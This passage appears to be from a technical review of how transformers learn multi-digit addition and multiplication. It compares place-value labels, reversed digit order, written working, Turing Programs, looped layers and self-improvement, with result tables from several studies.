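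The labels work because they contain part of the algorithm. A person has decided that digits of equal place value belong together, and a program finds the numbers in the text and labels their digits, including those the model writes. Good results with labels therefore show what a transformer can do once its digits are aligned, but not whether it could learn to align them. An even more direct method is to fix the attention pattern by hand. In a survey of earlier results, *Position as Probability* (2025) reports that a model with this help trained on six-digit sums and then added 50-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

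### Adding more than two numbers

Shared labels also work for three numbers, since every column still has a single label. Cho and colleagues trained three-layer models on sums of three numbers with up to 40 digits each, and the models stayed above 95% accuracy up to 90 digits.

The labels do not help when the number of operands grows, because they mark the place of a digit but not which number it belongs to. Results on sorting, where McLeish and colleagues trained models on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, show the same weakness:

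| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Abacus and FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |

With longer numbers, abacus embeddings beat FIRE. With longer lists, they did less than half as well.

In a second study, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) gave each digit two labels, one for its place value and one for the number it belongs to. The model also wrote out a running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96, it wrote 000, 750, 501 and 102, which are 0, 57, 105 and 201 with the units digit first. The second label links each new total to the number the model has to add next.

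The training sums had up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. After training, a two-layer model got at least 90% of sums right for every combination of count and length, up to 30 numbers with 30 digits each. To get a sum of the largest size right, it had to write 1,023 tokens without a mistake.

Both parts were necessary. Models with single place-value labels and no running totals scored close to zero outside the training range. Models with running totals but with FIRE or no position encoding failed to add 13 numbers of 13 digits each. With running totals, the model never adds more than two digits and a carry at a time, whereas without them each answer digit depends on more digits as the number of operands grows. Cho and colleagues proved that one layer with four attention heads is enough when the model writes running totals.

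### Why one label cannot align a product

In a sum, each digit belongs to one column. In a product, each digit belongs to several. Answer column $k$ needs every pair of digits $a_i$ and $b_j$ with $i + j = k$, whereas matching labels bring together only $a_k$ and $b_k$. For 653 × 49 = 31997, this gives:

| Column | Products needed | Column sum | Operand digits with the column's label |
|---|---|---|---|
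| Units | 3 × 9 | 27 | 3 and 9 |
| Tens | 5 × 9 and 3 × 4 | 57 | 5 and 4 |
| Hundreds | 6 × 9 and 5 × 4 | 74 | 6 |
| Thousands | 6 × 4 | 24 | None |

In the tens column, the labels match 5 with 4, but their product belongs in the hundreds.

No other way of assigning single labels would solve this. The 3 contributes to the units and the tens, so both columns would have to share its label. The 5 contributes to the tens and the hundreds, and the 6 to the hundreds and the thousands. Because these pairs overlap, all four columns and their digits would have the same label, which would give the model no information.

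In multiplication, labels still help if one number is short. When the second number has two digits, column $k$ needs only $a_k$ and $a_{k-1}$ from the first, plus both digits of the second. These are at fixed distances in the labels, however long the first number is. The carry depends on a few more digits to the right, also at fixed distances. As both numbers grow, the calculation uses digits at more distances, and each column has more products to add.

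#### Results with a short multiplier

Cho and colleagues trained models to multiply a two-digit number by a number of up to 40 digits, with the answer's digits written in reverse order. One-layer models failed even on the training problems. Models with two or more layers generalized to numbers of about 90 digits, while those with no position encoding or ordinary absolute position encoding did not generalize beyond the training lengths.

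They also proved that two layers with ten heads in total can do this task for first numbers whose maximum length grows exponentially with the network's width. In the construction, the first layer locates the two digits of the multiplier. The second layer copies those digits and five neighbouring digits of the first number to the current position.

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) covers multiplication by numbers of up to three digits. Each digit of the multiplier gets its own position vector, which is the same from everywhere in the text because that digit affects the whole answer. Relative positions align the longer number being multiplied with the product. The paper describes multiplication as significantly harder than addition, even with a single-digit multiplier.

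Xu and colleagues argue that relative or abacus encodings should suit multiplication because it follows the same rule at every place once it is broken into digit-by-digit steps. The separate steps do follow the same rule, but a model that writes only the answer has to combine many of them in one pass.

#### Results when both numbers are long

Place-value labels can still help a network multiply long numbers within the range of lengths it was trained on. McLeish and colleagues trained looped models, which apply a block of four layers four times, to multiply numbers of up to 15 digits. With abacus embeddings, the models were nearly perfect across this range without writing out any steps. Models with FIRE alone were less accurate on the longest pairs, and adding abacus embeddings improved their accuracy on those pairs.

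The network must therefore have found the pairs that the labels don't match directly. Its accuracy fell on longer numbers, so it did this only at familiar lengths. Training it also took eight times as much computation as training the addition models. Cho and colleagues' six-layer models, which had labels but no written steps, failed even on ten-digit products within the training range. The models in the two studies differ in both depth and training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the results. Satariyan and colleagues showed that putting spaces between digits can also help at familiar lengths.

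To handle longer numbers on both sides, Cho and colleagues again had the model write out its work. For 37 × 925 = 34225, it first writes the partial products 185, 074 and 333, with the units first:

| Partial product | As written | Place-value labels for adding |
|---|---|---|
| 37 × 5 = 185 | 5 8 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 37 × 2 = 074 | 4 7 0 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 37 × 9 = 333 | 3 3 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

Each row's labels start one higher than those of the row above, as when a person shifts each partial product one place to the left. The model then adds the rows into a running total with labels 2 to 6. Writing out the partial products gives each of their digits a single column, which the operand digits lack. Two further sets of labels show which digits to multiply and which rows to add.

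After training on numbers of up to ten digits, these models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with at least 78.55% accuracy. Models that wrote the same steps but used FIRE or no encoding mostly failed on problems larger than two 12-digit numbers. Since models with labels but no written steps had failed even within the training range, long multiplication appears to need both alignment and more steps.

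### Place-value labels in general-purpose models

The successes with place-value labels come from small models trained only on arithmetic or similar tasks. McLeish and colleagues did not test their method on natural language, and they note that a full version would have to find and reverse every number in the text. A program could do this quickly, but it would have to decide what counts as a number, because the digits of a date or a phone number have no place values to align.

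Adding the labels to an existing model is harder still. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) concludes that methods such as abacus embeddings often cannot be applied to models that have already been trained, and that fine-tuning on varied numerical examples is more consistently effective. Cho and colleagues combined their labels with RoPE, which many large models use, by rotating the vectors according to the shared labels instead of the ordinary positions. After training on numbers of up to 40 digits, a 12-layer model with this change did much better on sums of up to 100 digits than one with ordinary RoPE, which failed as soon as the numbers exceeded 40 digits. This model, too, learned only addition.

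Results from small models also don't transfer directly to large ones, because large models have trained on much longer texts. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with over a billion parameters on computer code, one with ALiBi, one with RoPE and one with no positional encoding. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned these models on their tasks and found no difference between them. They attribute this to the models' context of 1,024 tokens, which was much longer than any of the test problems.

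A 100-digit sum takes only about 300 single-digit tokens, so any large model has been trained on the positions it uses. Untrained positions made many of the small models fail, but they cannot explain why Gemini and Gemma gave misaligned answers to such sums. Those models still have to find matching digits at a distance that depends on the length of the numbers, and ordinary text contains few long sums from which they could learn to do this.

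## Experiments that change digit order or add computing steps

Place-value labels mark which digits belong together but don't change the calculation. Other experiments instead break the calculation into smaller steps by having the model write the units digit first, write out intermediate results or run the same layers repeatedly. If models fail because carrying is hard or because they have too few computing steps, these changes should help even without labels.

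### Reversed answers

In principle, a model that writes the units first needs only one column and a carry for each new digit. Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether trained models work this way. They trained six-layer transformers, with one token per character, on sums of up to three digits. They then replaced the first two answer digits with wrong ones and let the model write the third.

The units-first model got the third digit exactly right in 81% of cases and was never off by more than one. This fits a model that adds the current column correctly and infers a wrong carry from the false digit before it. The model that wrote the leading digit first got the third digit right only half the time, although that digit depends only on the operands' units digits. (When only the second digit was wrong, and only by one, it got 99.85% right. It could add the units, but wildly wrong digits before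 them threw it off.)

The same study compared four ways of writing the training examples:

| Format | Written after 128 + 367 | Tokens per example | Examples needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 495 | 13 | Only about 85% right after 10,000 |
| Units first | 594 | 15 | Over 4,000 |
| Short working | Each column's digit and carry, then 495 | 64 | 2,000 |
| Detailed working | The digits still to add and the full calculation for each column, then 495 | 281 | 1,000 |

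Written steps reduced the number of training examples the model needed but increased the total amount of text. Units-first training took roughly 60,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for training with short working and 281,000 with detailed working.

Part of the gap between the two digit orders may come from a difference in formatting. The units-first examples had a dollar sign at each end, which the examples in the usual order lacked. Lee and colleagues had found earlier that padding the numbers with zeros helped in both orders, and that such a symbol could replace the padding.

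They also replaced the digits and carries in the short working with random ones but kept the final answers correct. The models needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so they must have learned to ignore the working and compute the answer some other way. The extra tokens may have given them extra computing steps to do this, as padding did in Wu and colleagues' multiplication experiments.

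In larger models, the benefit of reversal depended on the task. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 Davinci on 1,000 examples per task, with spaces to separate the digits. Reversing the answer raised accuracy on addition from 34% to 81% but lowered it on subtraction from 85% to 66%. They suspect the model had to unlearn the usual order. When the model wrote out detailed working, its accuracy was 99.5% on both tasks.

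### Reversal and longer numbers

None of the models in the 2023 study could add numbers longer than those in training. A model trained in the usual digit order on numbers of up to seven digits failed on eight-digit numbers. A units-first model trained on one-digit and three-digit sums failed on four-digit sums and also on two-digit ones. Untrained positions can't explain the failure on two-digit sums, because they are shorter than the three-digit sums in training.

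Detailed working makes it possible to see what went wrong. Lee and colleagues gave a model trained on up to three digits the sum 8465 + 3541 = 12006, with different amounts of help:

| Help given | What the model did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Added 846 and 351 | 1197 |
| Both operands correctly split into digits | Added 846 and 354 | 1200 |
| Every step except the final answer | Left out a zero when copying the result | 1206 |

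The first two answers are correct sums of the wrong numbers, like the truncated additions that Zhou and colleagues found. In the last case, the model had no adding left to do and still lost a digit. Changing the digit order alone is therefore not enough to prevent errors, and neither is writing out steps if the model can't copy and line up the digits in them.

### Writing out a long multiplication

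In the 2023 study, reversing the answer's digits did little for two-digit multiplication, but detailed working helped a great deal. A carry in multiplication can be 10 or more, and a written digit reveals only the carry's last digit. Writing out the partial products removes this ambiguity. The working for 4728 × 3275 below uses a format from *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), which puts the units first and pads with zeros.

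| Step | Value | As written |
|---|---|---|
| 4728 × 5 | 23640 | 04632 |
| 4728 × 70 | 330960 | 069033 |
| Running total | 354600 | 006453 |
| 4728 × 200 | 945600 | 0065490 |
| Running total | 1300200 | 0020031 |
| 4728 × 3000 | 14184000 | 00048141 |
| Answer | 15484200 | 00248451 |

Each partial product uses a single digit of the second number, so its carries never exceed 8, and the digit just written is enough to determine the carry. Each running total adds only two numbers, so its carries are 0 or 1. Each written digit can therefore be computed from only a few earlier ones, however long the operands are.

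The price is length. For two $n$-digit numbers, the working and answer together take

$$\underbrace{\frac{3n^2+n}{2}}_{\text{partial products}} + \underbrace{\frac{3n^2-5n-2}{2}}_{\text{running totals}} + \underbrace{2n}_{\text{answer}} + \underbrace{3n-4}_{\text{symbols}} = 3n^2+3n-5$$

single-character tokens. That is 55 tokens for four-digit numbers, 325 for ten-digit numbers and 30,295 for 100-digit numbers, compared with 8, 20 and 200 for the answer alone. If a model wrote each token correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish 72% of ten-digit products without an error but only 28% of 20-digit products.

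The model can get a digit product or a carry wrong. It can also pick the wrong digit of the multiplier, write the wrong number of zeros, add digits from different columns or skip a row. Most of these are alignment errors. An early mistake also enters every later total.

*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) shows that a model can do each step of a multiplication almost perfectly and still get most products wrong. Ben Slama and Armetta trained Llama 3.2 3B to multiply a four- to six-digit number by a single digit, describing each step in words. Before the final stage of training, the model got at least 99% of each kind of step right: multiplying and adding small numbers, picking out a digit, and attaching a digit to the result. If each digit takes four steps and errors are independent, about 90% of the products should have been correct. Only 42.1% were,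 compared with 13.5% for a model that trained on the whole task without practising the steps first.

The model often stopped before finishing, and the researchers had to prompt it repeatedly to continue. It also reads digits in chunks, which makes it harder to pick out a single digit than it would be for a model that reads digit by digit.

### Adding many terms in one step

Written working helps only if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* tested a format without running totals on a six-layer model. The model writes every product separately and then adds them all on one line. For 983 × 43, it got all six products and their zeros right, but then wrote

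36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992,

when the sum is 42269. At its best, the model got 11.2% of 1,000 products right. The study concludes that adding up to nine terms at once is too much for six layers, and suggests adding them two at a time, but it did not test this.

This supports the step-count explanation only weakly. The study prints a single trace, and the terms in it have up to five digits. After training on addition of up to three digits, the same model got none of 486 four-digit additions right, so the length of the terms may matter as much as how many there are. Its GPT-2 tokenizer also groups digits irregularly, and each result comes from one random seed. In testing, the program sampled tokens from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, which adds errors when the working is long.

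### Turing Programs

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed working in which each line copies the previous one with a small change, much as a Turing machine changes its tape one cell at a time. For 4324 + 139 = 4463, the model writes:

| Line | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 432e + 13j (1, 3) | 4 + 9 = 13: write 3, carry 1 |
| 43c + 1d (0, 63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
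| 4d + b (0, 463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e + ^ (0, 4463) | 4 + nothing = 4 |
| 4463 | |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column the model is adding. On the next line, the model drops the two digits in that column and marks the ones before them, so the digits it needs are always the last in their numbers. The format aligns the digits as well as breaking the calculation into steps, although Hou and colleagues present it mainly as a way to provide the steps.

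In exchange, the model has to copy long strings, which ordinary transformers do badly on unfamiliar lengths. To improve copying, Hou and colleagues used a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens and lets others attend to the whole text without position information. Together, these heads can find where the last few digits occurred before and copy the digit that followed them. This works because a run of several digits rarely occurs twice in the same number.

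They trained a 12-layer model on operands of 2 to 50 digits and tested it at 100:

| Problem | Accuracy at 100 digits |
|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 97.1% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | 96.8% |

The working for a single 100-digit sum contains about 15,000 digits, so the model hardly ever miscopies one. Accuracy on long sums still varied considerably across five random seeds.

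In the multiplication format, each step multiplies one digit of the long number by the whole short number. For 4324 × 135, the first step is 4 × 135 = 540, so the model writes 0 and carries 54. A three-digit short number requires three single-digit multiplications per step instead of one, but this barely lowered accuracy. However, the number of multiplications per step doesn't grow with the length of the long number, and the experiment didn't test multiplying two long numbers.

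### Running the same layers more often

A model can also take more steps without writing them down. *ALTA*'s hand-built adder did this by repeating a layer, and *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trains a network to do the same. Training checks only the final answer, but the number of repetitions depends on the problem. The network predicts the whole answer at the end instead of one token at a time.

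The idea builds on Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L language. No RASP-L program is known for ordinary addition, copying or parity, but each has a solution that repeats a RASP-L program more times for longer inputs. For addition, one such loop could add every column separately and then move the carries one column per repetition:

| Repetition | Digits | Carry waiting to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7993 | Tens |
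| 1 | 7903 | Hundreds |
| 2 | 7003 | Thousands |
| 3 | 8003 | None |

In 4728 + 3275, the carry from the ones column passes through the tens and hundreds to the thousands. A looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, needs more repetitions as the carry chain gets longer, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't add them. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* reports that trained looped networks extended to longer inputs better than the baselines, so extra steps help.

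In McLeish and colleagues' models, repeating a block of layers and feeding the input into every layer removed most of the errors that remained with abacus embeddings, which label each digit's position in its number. But even without these changes, a model with the embeddings could add much longer numbers.

### A few long examples

If a network is capable of handling longer numbers but hasn't learned to, a few long examples might be enough to teach it. Hou and colleagues summarize a 2023 study in which Jelassi and colleagues trained a model to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers. After they added a few examples with 35-digit numbers to the training data, the model could multiply other 35-digit numbers by three-digit numbers. This approach, called priming, is not strictly length generalization, since training includes the tested length. The added examples probably taught the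 model to apply what it already knew at new positions and distances, since so few examples can't have taught it digit multiplication from scratch.

In the 2025 study, Lee and colleagues had the model generate its own long examples. They first trained a six-layer transformer without positional encoding on short problems with correct answers. They then had it answer 50,000 slightly longer problems, trained it on those answers without checking them against the correct ones, and repeated the process at the next length.

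When both operands and the answer were written units first, the model started with correct addition examples of up to 16 digits. Adding one digit per round, it reached 100 digits with near-perfect accuracy. In the usual digit order, the first attempt broke down after a few rounds because the model was training on its own wrong answers. Many of these were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in the batch. With this filter, a model that started with correct examples of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

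The usual order was therefore no barrier to long random sums, although these seldom contain long carry chains.

Multiplication needed more filtering. The model started with products of numbers up to five digits long, with written working. After seven rounds, it got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit products right and often left out steps. Lee and colleagues then trained five models with different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For five-by-six-digit products, this raised the share of correct training answers from 31% to 93.3%. Combining this agreement check with the length filter and a faster schedule led to perfect scores on ten-by-ten-digit products after 19 rounds.

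Written steps were essential for multiplication. According to Lee and colleagues, models trained on products without steps do so badly on slightly longer ones that the method can't begin. For addition, the same six-layer network needed only longer examples, without written steps.

### Carrying a state along the number

*Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) adds a small memory to the transformer. At each token, the network updates a state vector $h$ by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on that token, then passes the result to the attention layers. The network used for addition has no positional encoding.

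A state of two numbers is enough to carry. Let $(1,0)$ mean "no carry" and $(0,1)$ mean "carry". Each column then applies one of three matrices:

$$h_t = M_t h_{t-1}, \qquad M_{\text{stop}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{pass}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{generate}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In 4728 + 3275, the units generate a carry, the tens and hundreds pass it on, and the thousands stop it. The same rule applies in every column, so it works for numbers of any length.

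Mohri's two-layer network has a state of four numbers and learns its matrices from examples. After training on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, it got every sum right in tests of up to 1,000 digits, with nearly identical results across five random seeds. An ordinary two-layer transformer scored zero at 100 digits, but the comparison is weak because that model used learned absolute positions and had not been trained on the later positions.

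The input very probably pairs the digits already. Mohri describes the task as adding two numbers "digit-by-digit", with each column's sum deciding what happens to the carry. To choose the right matrix, the network needs both digits of a column at the same step. If one operand came after the other, a state of four numbers could not store hundreds of digits from the first until the second arrived. As with Wei's cellular automaton, the result shows that carrying over long distances is easy to learn once the digits are paired and a state moves along with them, but not that the network can pair them itself.

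### The methods side by side

Lengths are in digits per operand. For the self-improving models, the trained length is the longest for which they had correct answers.

| Method | What it supplies | Operation | Trained | Tested | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units first | Order | Addition | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4: fails | Carrying is not the only problem |
| Detailed working | Order, steps | Addition | 3 | 4: fails | Alignment |
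| Turing Programs | Steps, alignment | Addition | 50 | 100: 98% | Alignment and steps |
| Turing Programs | Steps, alignment | Multiplication by 1 or 3 digits | 50 | 100: 97% | Alignment and steps |
| Repeated layers with abacus embeddings | Order, steps, alignment | Addition | 20 | Up to 100: 99.1% | Mainly alignment, also steps |
| Priming | A few long examples | Multiplication by 3 digits | 5, plus a few with 35 | 35: succeeds | Training |
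| Self-improvement | Order, longer examples | Addition | 16 | 100: near-perfect | Training |
| Self-improvement | Longer examples | Addition | 10 | 70: over 98% | Training |
| Self-improvement | Order, steps, longer examples | Multiplication | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10: 100% | Steps and training |
| Rational Transductors | State, probably order and alignment | Addition | 10–40 | 1,000: 100% | Carrying is learnable once digits are aligned |

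The tested lengths are not directly comparable because the self-improving models eventually trained on the lengths in the table, using their own answers, while Turing Programs and Rational Transductors were tested on lengths that never appeared in training.
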